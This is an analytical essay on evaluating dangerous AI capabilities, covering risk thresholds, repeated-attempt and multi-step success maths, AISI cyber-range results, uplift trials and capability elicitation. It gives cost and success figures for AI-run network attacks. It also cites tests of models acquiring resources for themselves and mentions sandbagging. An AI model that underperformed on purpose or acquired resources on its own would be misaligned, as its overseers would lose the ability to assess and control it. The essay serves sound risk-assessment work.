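Nordhaus's asteroid example illustrates *fanaticism*, the view that a tiny probability of a vast enough harm can outweigh any certain moderate one. Even a risk-neutral evaluator is led to this view if there is no limit on how severe a harm can be. A one in 10¹⁵ chance of 10²⁰ deaths is 100,000 expected deaths, so preventing it would take priority over saving 10,000 people for certain. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed stranger who promises an enormous magical reward in return for a wallet. If the reward is large enough, an expected-value maximiser hands over the wallet.

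Fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough harm can be worse than a smaller but certain harm, is hard to avoid. A 99% chance of a million deaths seems worse than a certainty of 1,000. Cutting the probability by another hundredth of its value while multiplying the deaths by a thousand seems worse again. After 2,000 such steps, the probability is about 1 in 540 million, but if every step makes things worse, the final gamble is worse than the certainty of 1,000 deaths. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that we must accept this conclusion, deny that A is worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, or say that at some point a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in harm. Hayden Wilkinson defends the first option in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022).

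Another response is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men ignore. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion for himself. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion, and neither rests on a principle that everyone would have to accept.

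The result also depends on how we divide up the risk. A 1% chance of disaster could come from a thousand separate routes, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Someone who applied Buffon's rule to one route at a time would ignore them all. A developer who judged the risk of each query separately would make the same mistake. Any threshold has to apply to the whole decision, including every use of the system.

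In practice, risks to people now alive don't lead to fanaticism. Even a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of killing all 8 billion of them would add only 0.000008 expected deaths. The problem returns if severity includes future generations, who could number 10¹⁶ or more.

People can also overreact to small probabilities without calculating expected harm. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee in which the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 and $18. Sunstein argues that strong emotions make people focus on how bad an outcome is rather than how likely it is, and so demand precautions that may cost more than they are worth. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he nevertheless supports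 some additional spending to guard against catastrophes.

### Risk thresholds for AI

A *risk threshold* is a limit on the probability of harm of a given severity, as in the accident rules. AI developers instead mostly use *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that require extra safeguards. Koessler and colleagues criticise developers for focusing on whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm and giving too little attention to how likely that is. This can make the thresholds too strict if, for example, few people who want to misuse the model can access it.

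They recommend using risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds. A regulator, or failing that a company, decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then identify how a capability could lead to harm and estimate the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. This makes it possible to treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently, because both limits can use the same unit, such as expected deaths. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

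The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably, and companies have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each step in a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent or releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the final estimate. Until the estimates improve, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. They also favour a larger margin of safety for harms that are more severe or harder to reverse, a mild form of risk-averse weighting.

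Developers have been slow to take up these proposals. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they still mostly use capability thresholds to decide which risks are acceptable, though newer research recommends quantitative risk tiers and detailed scenarios. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the policy that scored 0% on the criterion of stating risk tolerance as severity times probability also scored 0% on an easier one, which requires only described scenarios with probabilities. Its thresholds refer to capabilities that could cause "severe public safety risks" but don't specify how likely such harm would have to be.

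How averse an evaluator is to rare catastrophes is a separate question from how carefully to measure their risk. Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an AI-enabled attack that kills at least 100 people. The limit for deadlier attacks depends on its slope on a log-log plot of probability against deaths. For 10,000 deaths, a risk-neutral slope of −1 would allow a chance of 1 in 100,000, and a slope of −2 would allow 1 in 10 million. An evaluator estimates a 1% chance that someone attempts such an attack with the model, a 5% chance that the model then succeeds at its part, and a 1% chance that other defences then fail. The combined probability is 5 in a million, which is within the risk-neutral limit but above the stricter one.

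If each of those three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from about 1 in 5 million to 1 in 7,000. The model fails the steeper limit across that whole range, so better measurement wouldn't change a risk-averse regulator's decision. A risk-neutral regulator can't tell whether the model passes, so it has more reason to pay for further tests.

The same is true of Model B, which has a 5% success rate on a task with a severity of 10,000. If that rate comes from one success in 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13% to 25%, and the expected harm from about 13 units to 2,500. Switching from risk neutrality to Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² would at most double any of these harm estimates. An evaluator of this model would learn far more from repeating the severe task than from deciding which attitude to risk is right.

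## Why can a modest average score hide a dangerous capability?

In the earlier example of 100 harmful tasks, Model B succeeds at the severe task in 5% of its attempts. Someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success, and 50 tries raise the chance to 92%. An attacker may need only one success, but the mean score hides these odds. A mean can also hide a dangerous capability if a task takes many steps, if a few tasks matter far more than the rest, or if a few users can achieve far more with the system than everyone else.

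### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1%, this is 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, one success takes 1/p attempts on average, so its average cost is the price of an attempt divided by p. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gives prices for a full-length attempt at a simulated network attack in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026): about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the last two and run them privately. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, a success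 would cost about $8,500 on average with Claude Opus 4.6 and $119 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro also got the least far of the three models in AISI's tests.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how much repetition helps language models solve maths and programming problems, allowing up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On a test of real software faults, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt per fault and 56% with 250, the most allowed on that test. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

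Even a few extra attempts could change the ranking. With the same supporting software and one attempt per fault, GPT-4o fixed 24% of the faults for a total of $39, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. The DeepSeek model scored lowest with one attempt, but with five it fixed 29.6% for $10.80.

### Why the formula overestimates the gain

The formula predicts even larger gains than these. If every software fault had a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, five attempts would have fixed 58% of them and 20 attempts 97%. The formula overestimates the gains because the faults differ in difficulty. A model fixes some of them almost every time, so repeated attempts add little, and it almost never fixes others.

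The table shows three tests on which a model's average success rate is 1%.

| Chance of success on each task | Tasks solved at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% on every task | 63% |
| 1.99% on half the tasks, 0.01% on the other half | 44% |
| 100% on one task in a hundred, zero on the rest | 1% |

The formula is concave in p, so by Jensen's inequality, unequal chances always reduce the share of tasks solved for a given average. If the tasks are harmful, a user who keeps trying can complete most of them with the first model. The last model has only one harmful capability, but anyone can use it successfully on the first attempt.

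*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how differences between tasks produce the slower improvement. It uses Brown and colleagues' data on Pythia, a family of small open models, attempting 128 maths problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially as the number of attempts grew, as the formula predicts. The average over all the problems improved much more slowly and followed a power law.

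A simple case shows why. Suppose the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that k attempts all fail is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1/(k + 1)

If success rates are spread evenly across tasks between 0 and 2%, so that they average 1%, about 5% of the tasks remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts at each, and doubling the number of attempts roughly halves that share. If every task had a 1% success rate, only 0.004% would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. On a single task with a 50% success rate, each additional attempt halves the chance that every attempt fails.

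Schaeffer and colleagues prove, more generally, that if the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1) when p is very small, then the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts falls in proportion to k^(−b) for large k. The reverse also holds under mild conditions. With b = 1/3, making ten times as many attempts cuts the unsolved share by only slightly more than half.

Evaluators can also forecast what many more attempts would achieve by fitting a curve to the success rates of the individual tasks. On simulated data, where Schaeffer and colleagues knew the true value of b, this method's error in estimating it was about a tenth of the usual method's. The forecast requires the number of successes on each task, which a published mean leaves out.

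Repeated attempts help little when the chance of success is close to zero. Brown and colleagues found that the Pythia models solved none of a set of programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the same problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000.

The user also has to recognise the attempt that worked. With 10,000 attempts per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 98.4% of a set of maths problems. But when the researchers picked the final answer by majority vote or with a second model that scored the candidates, they got at most about 41% right. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised that figure by less than one percentage point.

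A 1% success rate is more worrying in network attacks than in laboratory work, because an attacker who tries to break into a computer can tell when an attempt has worked. Someone with a hundred different laboratory protocols, of which one is correct, may have to test them all, and each test takes time and uses up materials.

### Getting caught

Failed attempts can also alert the defender. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, leads to the attacker's capture with probability d, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. The chance of success before capture is

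p + (1 − p − d)p + (1 − p − d)²p + … = p/(p + d)

With p = 1% and d = 10%, this chance is 1/11, or about 9%, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. It rises to 50% if d is 1%, and to 91% if d is 0.1%.

The success rate per attempt can rank the less dangerous of two models as the more dangerous one. Suppose each model keeps trying until it succeeds or is detected. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts and is detected in 20% has a 20% chance of succeeding before it is detected. A model that succeeds in only 1% and is detected in 0.1% has a 91% chance.

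Detection protects a single target better than it protects a whole country. If an attacker who is caught loses access only to that target, they can move on to the next. With a 9% chance of success per target, the chance of at least one success is 61% after ten targets and 91% after 25, provided the targets' defences work independently and nobody traces the attacks to their source.

### Long chains of steps

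If a task has k steps, each step succeeds with probability q and any failure ends the attempt, then the chance of completing the task is qᵏ. For 32 steps:

| Reliability per step | Average number of steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 96% | 17.5 | 27% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

A test that scored each step of a long task separately would give one model 90% and another 98%, but the second is about 15 times as likely to finish the whole task. A model can therefore be reliable on most steps and still rarely finish, and a small improvement in that reliability can make success common.

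AI agents can often retry a failed step, so calculating their success rate requires both this formula and the one for repeated attempts. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on a single try at any step. With one try per step, it would complete all 32 steps about once in four billion runs. With five tries per step, the same model would complete each step 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97% of the time and all 32 steps in 36% of runs. With ten tries per step, it would complete all 32 in 97% of runs.

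### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI has tested models on a chain of this length, a 32-step attack on a simulated network called The Last Ones. The attack runs from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which has four subnets and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

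Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of 32 steps (69%), while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 (50%). That lead is clear but unremarkable, yet Mythos Preview sometimes took over the entire network, which Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

If a model were equally reliable at every step, an average of 22 steps would mean about 97.6% reliability per step and a 46% chance of finishing, which is compatible with three successes in ten attempts. But the steps aren't equally hard. In AISI's July 2026 comparison, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell from such runs whether a model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

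A single difficult step makes progress harder to predict. If a model has a 99.5% success rate on each of 31 steps and 35% on one other, its chance of finishing the task is 30%. If it then improves only on the difficult step, to 90%, that chance rises to 77%. Evaluators can get some warning of such a jump by recording where attempts stop, but very little from the average alone.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Under the equal-steps formula, the success rate rises from 30% to 60% if the reliability of each step rises only from 96.3% to 98.4%. Each version made just ten attempts, so luck could explain part of the difference. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

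The May report gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 3 out of 10 on The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which covers AISI's first test of that model, gives 2 out of 10. It also lists average scores on separate, short expert-level exercises, where GPT-5.5 had 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and the older GPT-5.4 52.4%. GPT-5.4 never completed the 32-step attack in AISI's April tests, yet its average on the short exercises was less than 20 points below those of the two models that could sometimes complete it.

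AISI has since built harder networks. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker to find, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

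| Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks | AISI's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
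| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | December 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | December 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in AISI's July comparison, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Yet it failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while its successors succeeded every time. None of the three models AISI tested on Zero Energy succeeded only occasionally, so anyone relying on rare successes as an early warning would have had no warning.

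Success was also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. During the attack, the models developed techniques that AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows's security features, and the network was small, with no real users or cloud services. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI considers its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Help Net Security notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

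The most important thing missing from these tests is a human defender. AISI did not penalize actions that would set off security alerts on The Last Ones, so d in the capture formula was zero. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond. If defenders had a 3% chance of detecting and stopping the attacker at each of 32 steps, an attack that would otherwise always succeed would succeed only 38% of the time, and a 30% success rate would fall to 11%.

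Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided. Even a small share would be many companies. He also expected models that anyone can download to reach a similar level during 2027. Developers can't monitor or withdraw such models once people have downloaded them.

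### Time horizons

METR, a research non-profit, measures how models' reliability falls as tasks get longer, mostly using software tasks. A model's *50% time horizon* is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its *80% time horizon*, for tasks it completes 80% of the time, is shorter. AISI applies the same idea to short cyber exercises and estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on those that take human experts 16 minutes.

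Neither horizon is the limit of what a model can do. Suppose the chance of failure is the same for every minute of human work in the task. This is the chain of steps again, with minutes as the steps. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

0.5^(t/T)

For a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours, this gives:

| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 99% | 9 minutes |
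| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 10% | 33 hours |
| 1% | 66 hours |

The top of the table matters to an employer who wants to hand over work without checking it, while the bottom matters to an attacker who loses nothing by failing. With a hundred independent attempts, the attacker has a 63% chance of completing a 66-hour task at least once.

On the same assumption, rare successes quickly become common. Each time the 50% horizon doubles, the chance of success on a given task rises to its square root, so a 1% chance becomes 10% after one doubling and 32% after two. Using METR's data, AISI estimates that the 80% horizon on software tasks has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, the rise from 1% to 32% could take less than nine months.

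These estimates are least certain for the long tasks that matter most here. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

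AISI has the same difficulty. Only six of its exercises take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI can't tell from them how sharply the model's reliability declines beyond that length. The formula above relies on an assumption instead. The true chance of success could be far below the figures in the table if long tasks contain a few very difficult steps, or above them if the model can notice and repair its own mistakes.

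Scores also depend on how much text a model may process in each attempt. AISI limits each attempt at these exercises to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest exercises every time under that limit, and it also solved the sixth every time when the limit was removed. More generally, AISI has found that raising such limits changes both the measured capability and how fast it appears to grow.

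### A few tasks that matter

Many evaluations average over tasks of very different importance. AISI can compare models over time on a set of 70 cyber exercises, only eight of which are at expert level. If a model that had failed all eight learned to solve two, its average over the 70 would rise by less than three percentage points. AISI makes such a change visible by reporting results for each level of difficulty. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later AISI measured a success rate of 73% for Mythos Preview.

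A modest average score can also hide a beneficial capability. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI had a set of 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved. A model that solves one scores 1.5%, and a model that solves three scores 4%. Those scores would fail a school exam, but each correct solution is new mathematics because nobody had solved these problems before. The failed attempts use only computing time and the effort of checking the answers.

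Adding easier problems can hide the achievement completely. Suppose an evaluator combines the 68 open problems with 1,000 textbook exercises. One model solves 950 exercises and no open problems, for an average of 89%. Another solves 930 exercises and three open problems, for an average of 87%. The first model has the higher average, although the second has produced three results that no textbook contains.

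Counting solutions is also a crude measure, because it gives famous and obscure problems equal weight, and mathematicians may disagree about how much each is worth. A second solution to the same problem usually adds little, whereas a second attack with the same method can do as much damage as the first.

Developers may use average scores to decide whether to test a model thoroughly. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes how developers sometimes judge a new model safe because it scores consistently lower than an older one they have already cleared. This saves effort when abilities rise and fall together. But the report warns that two models can perform similarly on general tests while one is better in a narrow area relevant to a threat. A new ability, such as operating a computer, may also need its own tests, even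 if the model seems weaker on the usual ones.

For such cases, the report suggests testing the *bottlenecks*, the abilities that experts think most attackers lack. If novices can't make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory skill, a test of whether the model can supply that skill is more informative than its average score on a thousand biology questions. This approach depends on the experts having identified the right bottleneck.

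### A few users who matter

A model's danger also depends on who uses it. Evaluators can estimate uplift by giving a model to a random half of a group of people and comparing their results with those of the other half. This estimate is an average, so it may be close to zero even if the model makes a large difference to a few participants.

In Hong and colleagues' (2026) laboratory trial of 153 novices, 5.2% of those with a language model completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. These percentages represent roughly four and five people, so one more or one fewer success would have changed the comparison considerably. Hong and colleagues combined results from the separate laboratory tasks and estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

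The trial is good evidence that these models did not make laboratory work easy for most novices, but much weaker evidence that they had no effect, because the interval includes both a 26% reduction and an increase to more than two and a half times the baseline. Small effects can also compound over several stages. If a job had three independent stages and the model multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, it would multiply the chance of completing the whole job by 2.7. At the two ends of the interval, that multiplier would be 0.4 and 18.

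The protocol-writing study mentioned earlier found a larger effect. Its figure of 4.7 is a ratio of odds, so if 10% of people had succeeded without the model, 34% would have succeeded with it. The two results are compatible because writing a protocol is only one step, and someone with a good protocol can still fail in the lab.

We can't learn much about the most able users from either result. A random sample of 153 people will include one or two from the top 1% by ability on average, but there is a 21% chance that it will include none. The chance that both groups contain at least one is about 29%. Even then, comparing one person with another can't separate the model's effect from the other differences between them.

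An average could hide a large gain among a small group of highly skilled users. Suppose that without a model, 10% of the most skilled 1% of users and 5% of everyone else can complete a dangerous task. The model raises the success rate of the most skilled users to 60% but doesn't help anyone else. Overall success rises from 5.05% to 5.55%. A trial comparing people with and without the model would need more than 30,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. If the researchers recruited only from the most skilled 1%, about 20 in each group would usually be enough.

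Trained specialists might do more with such a model than even the most capable 1% of novices. As an example of what specialists can do, Musheno's primer for CSIS describes researchers who reported in August 2026 that they had used AI models trained on genetic sequences to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 worked.

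A success rate of about 5% was enough because the team could run 300 tests and recognise the successes. But this was a research project, not an uplift trial, so no second team of experts worked without AI. The result therefore can't show how much of the success was due to the models.

Comparing a model with experts also doesn't show how much the model would help a person. CSIS cites AISI's 2025 finding that leading models did better than experts at some laboratory troubleshooting. But an expert might gain little from a model that mostly repeats what they know, or a great deal from one that fills the single gap in their knowledge. AISI's Zero Energy test doesn't answer this question for network attacks either, because the models worked alone and AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker.

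Musheno recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model. Such tests are feasible for experts, since a large effect would show up in a small group. They are much harder for organisations, because few would volunteer for a controlled trial, and a large one can assign its own specialists to the steps the model gets wrong.

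## How many attempts does it take to find or rule out a rare success?

AISI usually gave each model about ten attempts at a simulated network attack. Ten failures do not show that a model can't do the task, because a model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts would still fail all ten about 6% of the time.

### What a run of failures can rule out

After n independent attempts that all fail, the upper limit on a model's success rate p is the rate at which the chance of such a run, (1 − p)ⁿ, drops to 5%:

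p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten failures the limit is 26%. This is a one-sided 95% *confidence limit*, so an evaluator who always calculates it this way will set the limit below the true rate in at most 5% of tests. The probability that this particular model's success rate is below 26% may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the evaluator knew about the model beforehand.

For larger n, the limit is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*.

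| Attempts, all of them failures | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance that a model with a 1% success rate fails every time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero |

A few successes don't determine the rate very precisely either. With a two-sided 95% interval, three successes in ten attempts are consistent with any rate from about 7% to 65%. Thirty successes in 100 attempts narrow the range to between about 21% and 40%.

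Published evaluations often use samples of this size. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), three models each made 18 attempts to program and combine four attack algorithms for testing medical software. GPT-4o failed seven times, and the 95% interval for its failure rate is 20% to 61%. The other two models succeeded every time, but by the formula above, each could still have a failure rate of up to 15%.

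Many benchmarks allow only one attempt per task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a software repair test and found that a model's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The test has 500 tasks, so a new capability that solves one more task would add only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from the variation between runs.

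Ruling out a danger takes even more attempts if an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose an evaluator wants to be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding. The success rate per attempt must then be below about 0.05%, and the evaluator would need to see about 5,800 failures and no successes. In general, the evaluator needs about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker can make. A full attempt at AISI's 32-step network attack with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $85, so 5,800 attempts would cost nearly $500,000.

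### Splitting a task into stages

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate small success rates with far fewer attempts. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains and tests both methods.

The *milestone method* divides a task into stages that the model must complete in order. Evaluators start the model at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and measure how often it completes that stage. They then multiply the results:

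P(whole task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stage 2) × …

If a task has four stages and the model completes each one 10% of the time, it completes the whole task once in 10,000 attempts on average. Finding a single success by testing the whole task would take thousands of attempts, but a few dozen attempts at each stage give a rough estimate of the overall success rate.

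The method can produce a very low limit even when the model fails every attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of whether two early Gemini models could set up infrastructure or acquire resources for themselves. On one task with four stages, both models failed all ten attempts at every stage. Phuong and colleagues reported, with 97.5% credibility, that the chance of completing the whole task was below 1 in 2,700. With 40 failures at the whole task instead, the same statistical method would have given a limit of about 1 in 12. The difference comes from the assumption that the model has to pass through all four stages.

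Phuong and colleagues used their second method, *expert best-of-N*, when a model couldn't complete a stage. At each step, the model produces several actions, ranked by how likely it was to choose them. A human expert then picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the action ranked i-th, the estimated probability of that step is 1/(i(i + 1)), which gives 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives the estimate for the whole task.

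### Checking the estimates against direct tests

Højmark and colleagues compared both methods with direct sampling on ten tasks that GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo could sometimes solve. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each stage 100 times separately.

The milestone method worked well when a full run counted as a success only if the model completed every stage in the planned order. The directly measured success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for only one of the ten tasks. When any run that ended with the right answer counted, however the model reached it, the measured rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it.

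The models had found other routes to the answer. If a model has a 1% chance of success by the planned route and a separate 5% chance by an unplanned one, the milestone method estimates a 1% chance of success, but the true chance is about 6%. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a natural order, so the error may be larger for tasks like debugging a large program, which people can start in many places.

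The expert method did worse, underestimating the success rate on every task and giving estimates that had little relation to the measured rates. The formula allows a probability of at most 1/2 per step, even if almost any action would have worked. On a ten-step task where the model's first choice is always right, it gives an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024, even though the model can do the task reliably. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, avoids this error by weighting each action by how likely the model was to take it unaided.

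A hundred runs can't measure a success rate far below 1%, so these tests don't show how large the errors are for successes that rare. But the errors they did find are dangerous, because a developer who relied on either method would usually underestimate a model's capabilities.

### What a failure erases

We can't work out how the risk grows over many attempts from an estimate for one attempt alone, even a correct one. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the growth depends on how much progress a failure erases. In one case, every failure sends the model back to the start. In the other, the model keeps every stage it has completed.

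Let p be the chance of completing each of k stages and B the total number of attempts, where each try at a single stage counts as one. When p is small and success is still unlikely, the chance of completing the task is roughly

B × pᵏ if each failure erases all progress

(B × p)ᵏ / k! if the model keeps its progress

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied exact versions of these formulas to Google DeepMind's record of ten failures at each of four stages. They calculated, at 97.5% confidence, that if failures erase all progress, a model could make 185 attempts before the risk of success might exceed 1%, but only ten if failures erase none.

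If the model has an 8.8% chance of passing each stage, 50 attempts give it less than a 0.3% chance of completing the task when it has to restart after each failure, but about a 65% chance when it keeps its progress. Keeping progress is often closer to a real network attack, because an intruder who fails at one step may still control the computers already captured.

Both figures also assume that no hidden cause makes attempts succeed or fail together. Suppose an attack has two stages, and a flaw present in 1% of networks makes both easy, while all other networks are secure. Separate tests on randomly chosen networks would give a 1% success rate for each stage. Multiplying those rates gives 1 in 10,000, but the full attack would work on 1 network in 100.

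### Why a default setup can miss a capability

Three hundred failures put an upper bound on the success rate only for the combination of model, prompt, tools and budget that was tested. If that setup makes success impossible, even a million attempts would not show whether the model has the capability. Careful elicitation therefore matters as much as the number of attempts.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an extreme example. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of cases in a test of one kind of software vulnerability. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

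A low token limit can also hide a capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the 32-step network attack with a limit below 30 million tokens. About 8% of AISI's shorter cyber tasks also required at least 10 million. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much capability evaluations miss under ordinary limits. They raised the token limits, had models summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and let them submit more than one answer. The table shows the average gain from raising only the token limit, from the usual limit (or the top of the usual range) to the one used in the study.

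| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

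The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the token limits were already generous. AISI reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on those tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, extra tokens did seem to make little difference. The FrontierMath figure is less certain because the study used only 12 problems. On AISI's short cyber exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds.

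McFadyen and colleagues also distinguished *reach*, the share of tasks a model can solve, from *reliability*, how often it solves the tasks within its reach. Newer models had greater reach on every test where the researchers measured it, and greater reliability on all but HealthBench. But each model attempted each task only five times under the same conditions, and a task counted as within reach only if the model solved it at least twice. This threshold excludes lucky successes, but also most rare capabilities, since a model with a 10% success rate on a task has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts but only an 8% chance of solving it at least twice.

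Because evaluators can't try every possible setup, METR (2024) proposed in its guidelines that they start with basic elicitation and then judge which of the remaining failures would be easy to fix. A model that plans an attack correctly but mistypes a command is closer to success than one that can't work out where to start, although a yes-or-no score counts both as failures. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends checking whether a low score is due to a refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance (*sandbagging*).

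### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

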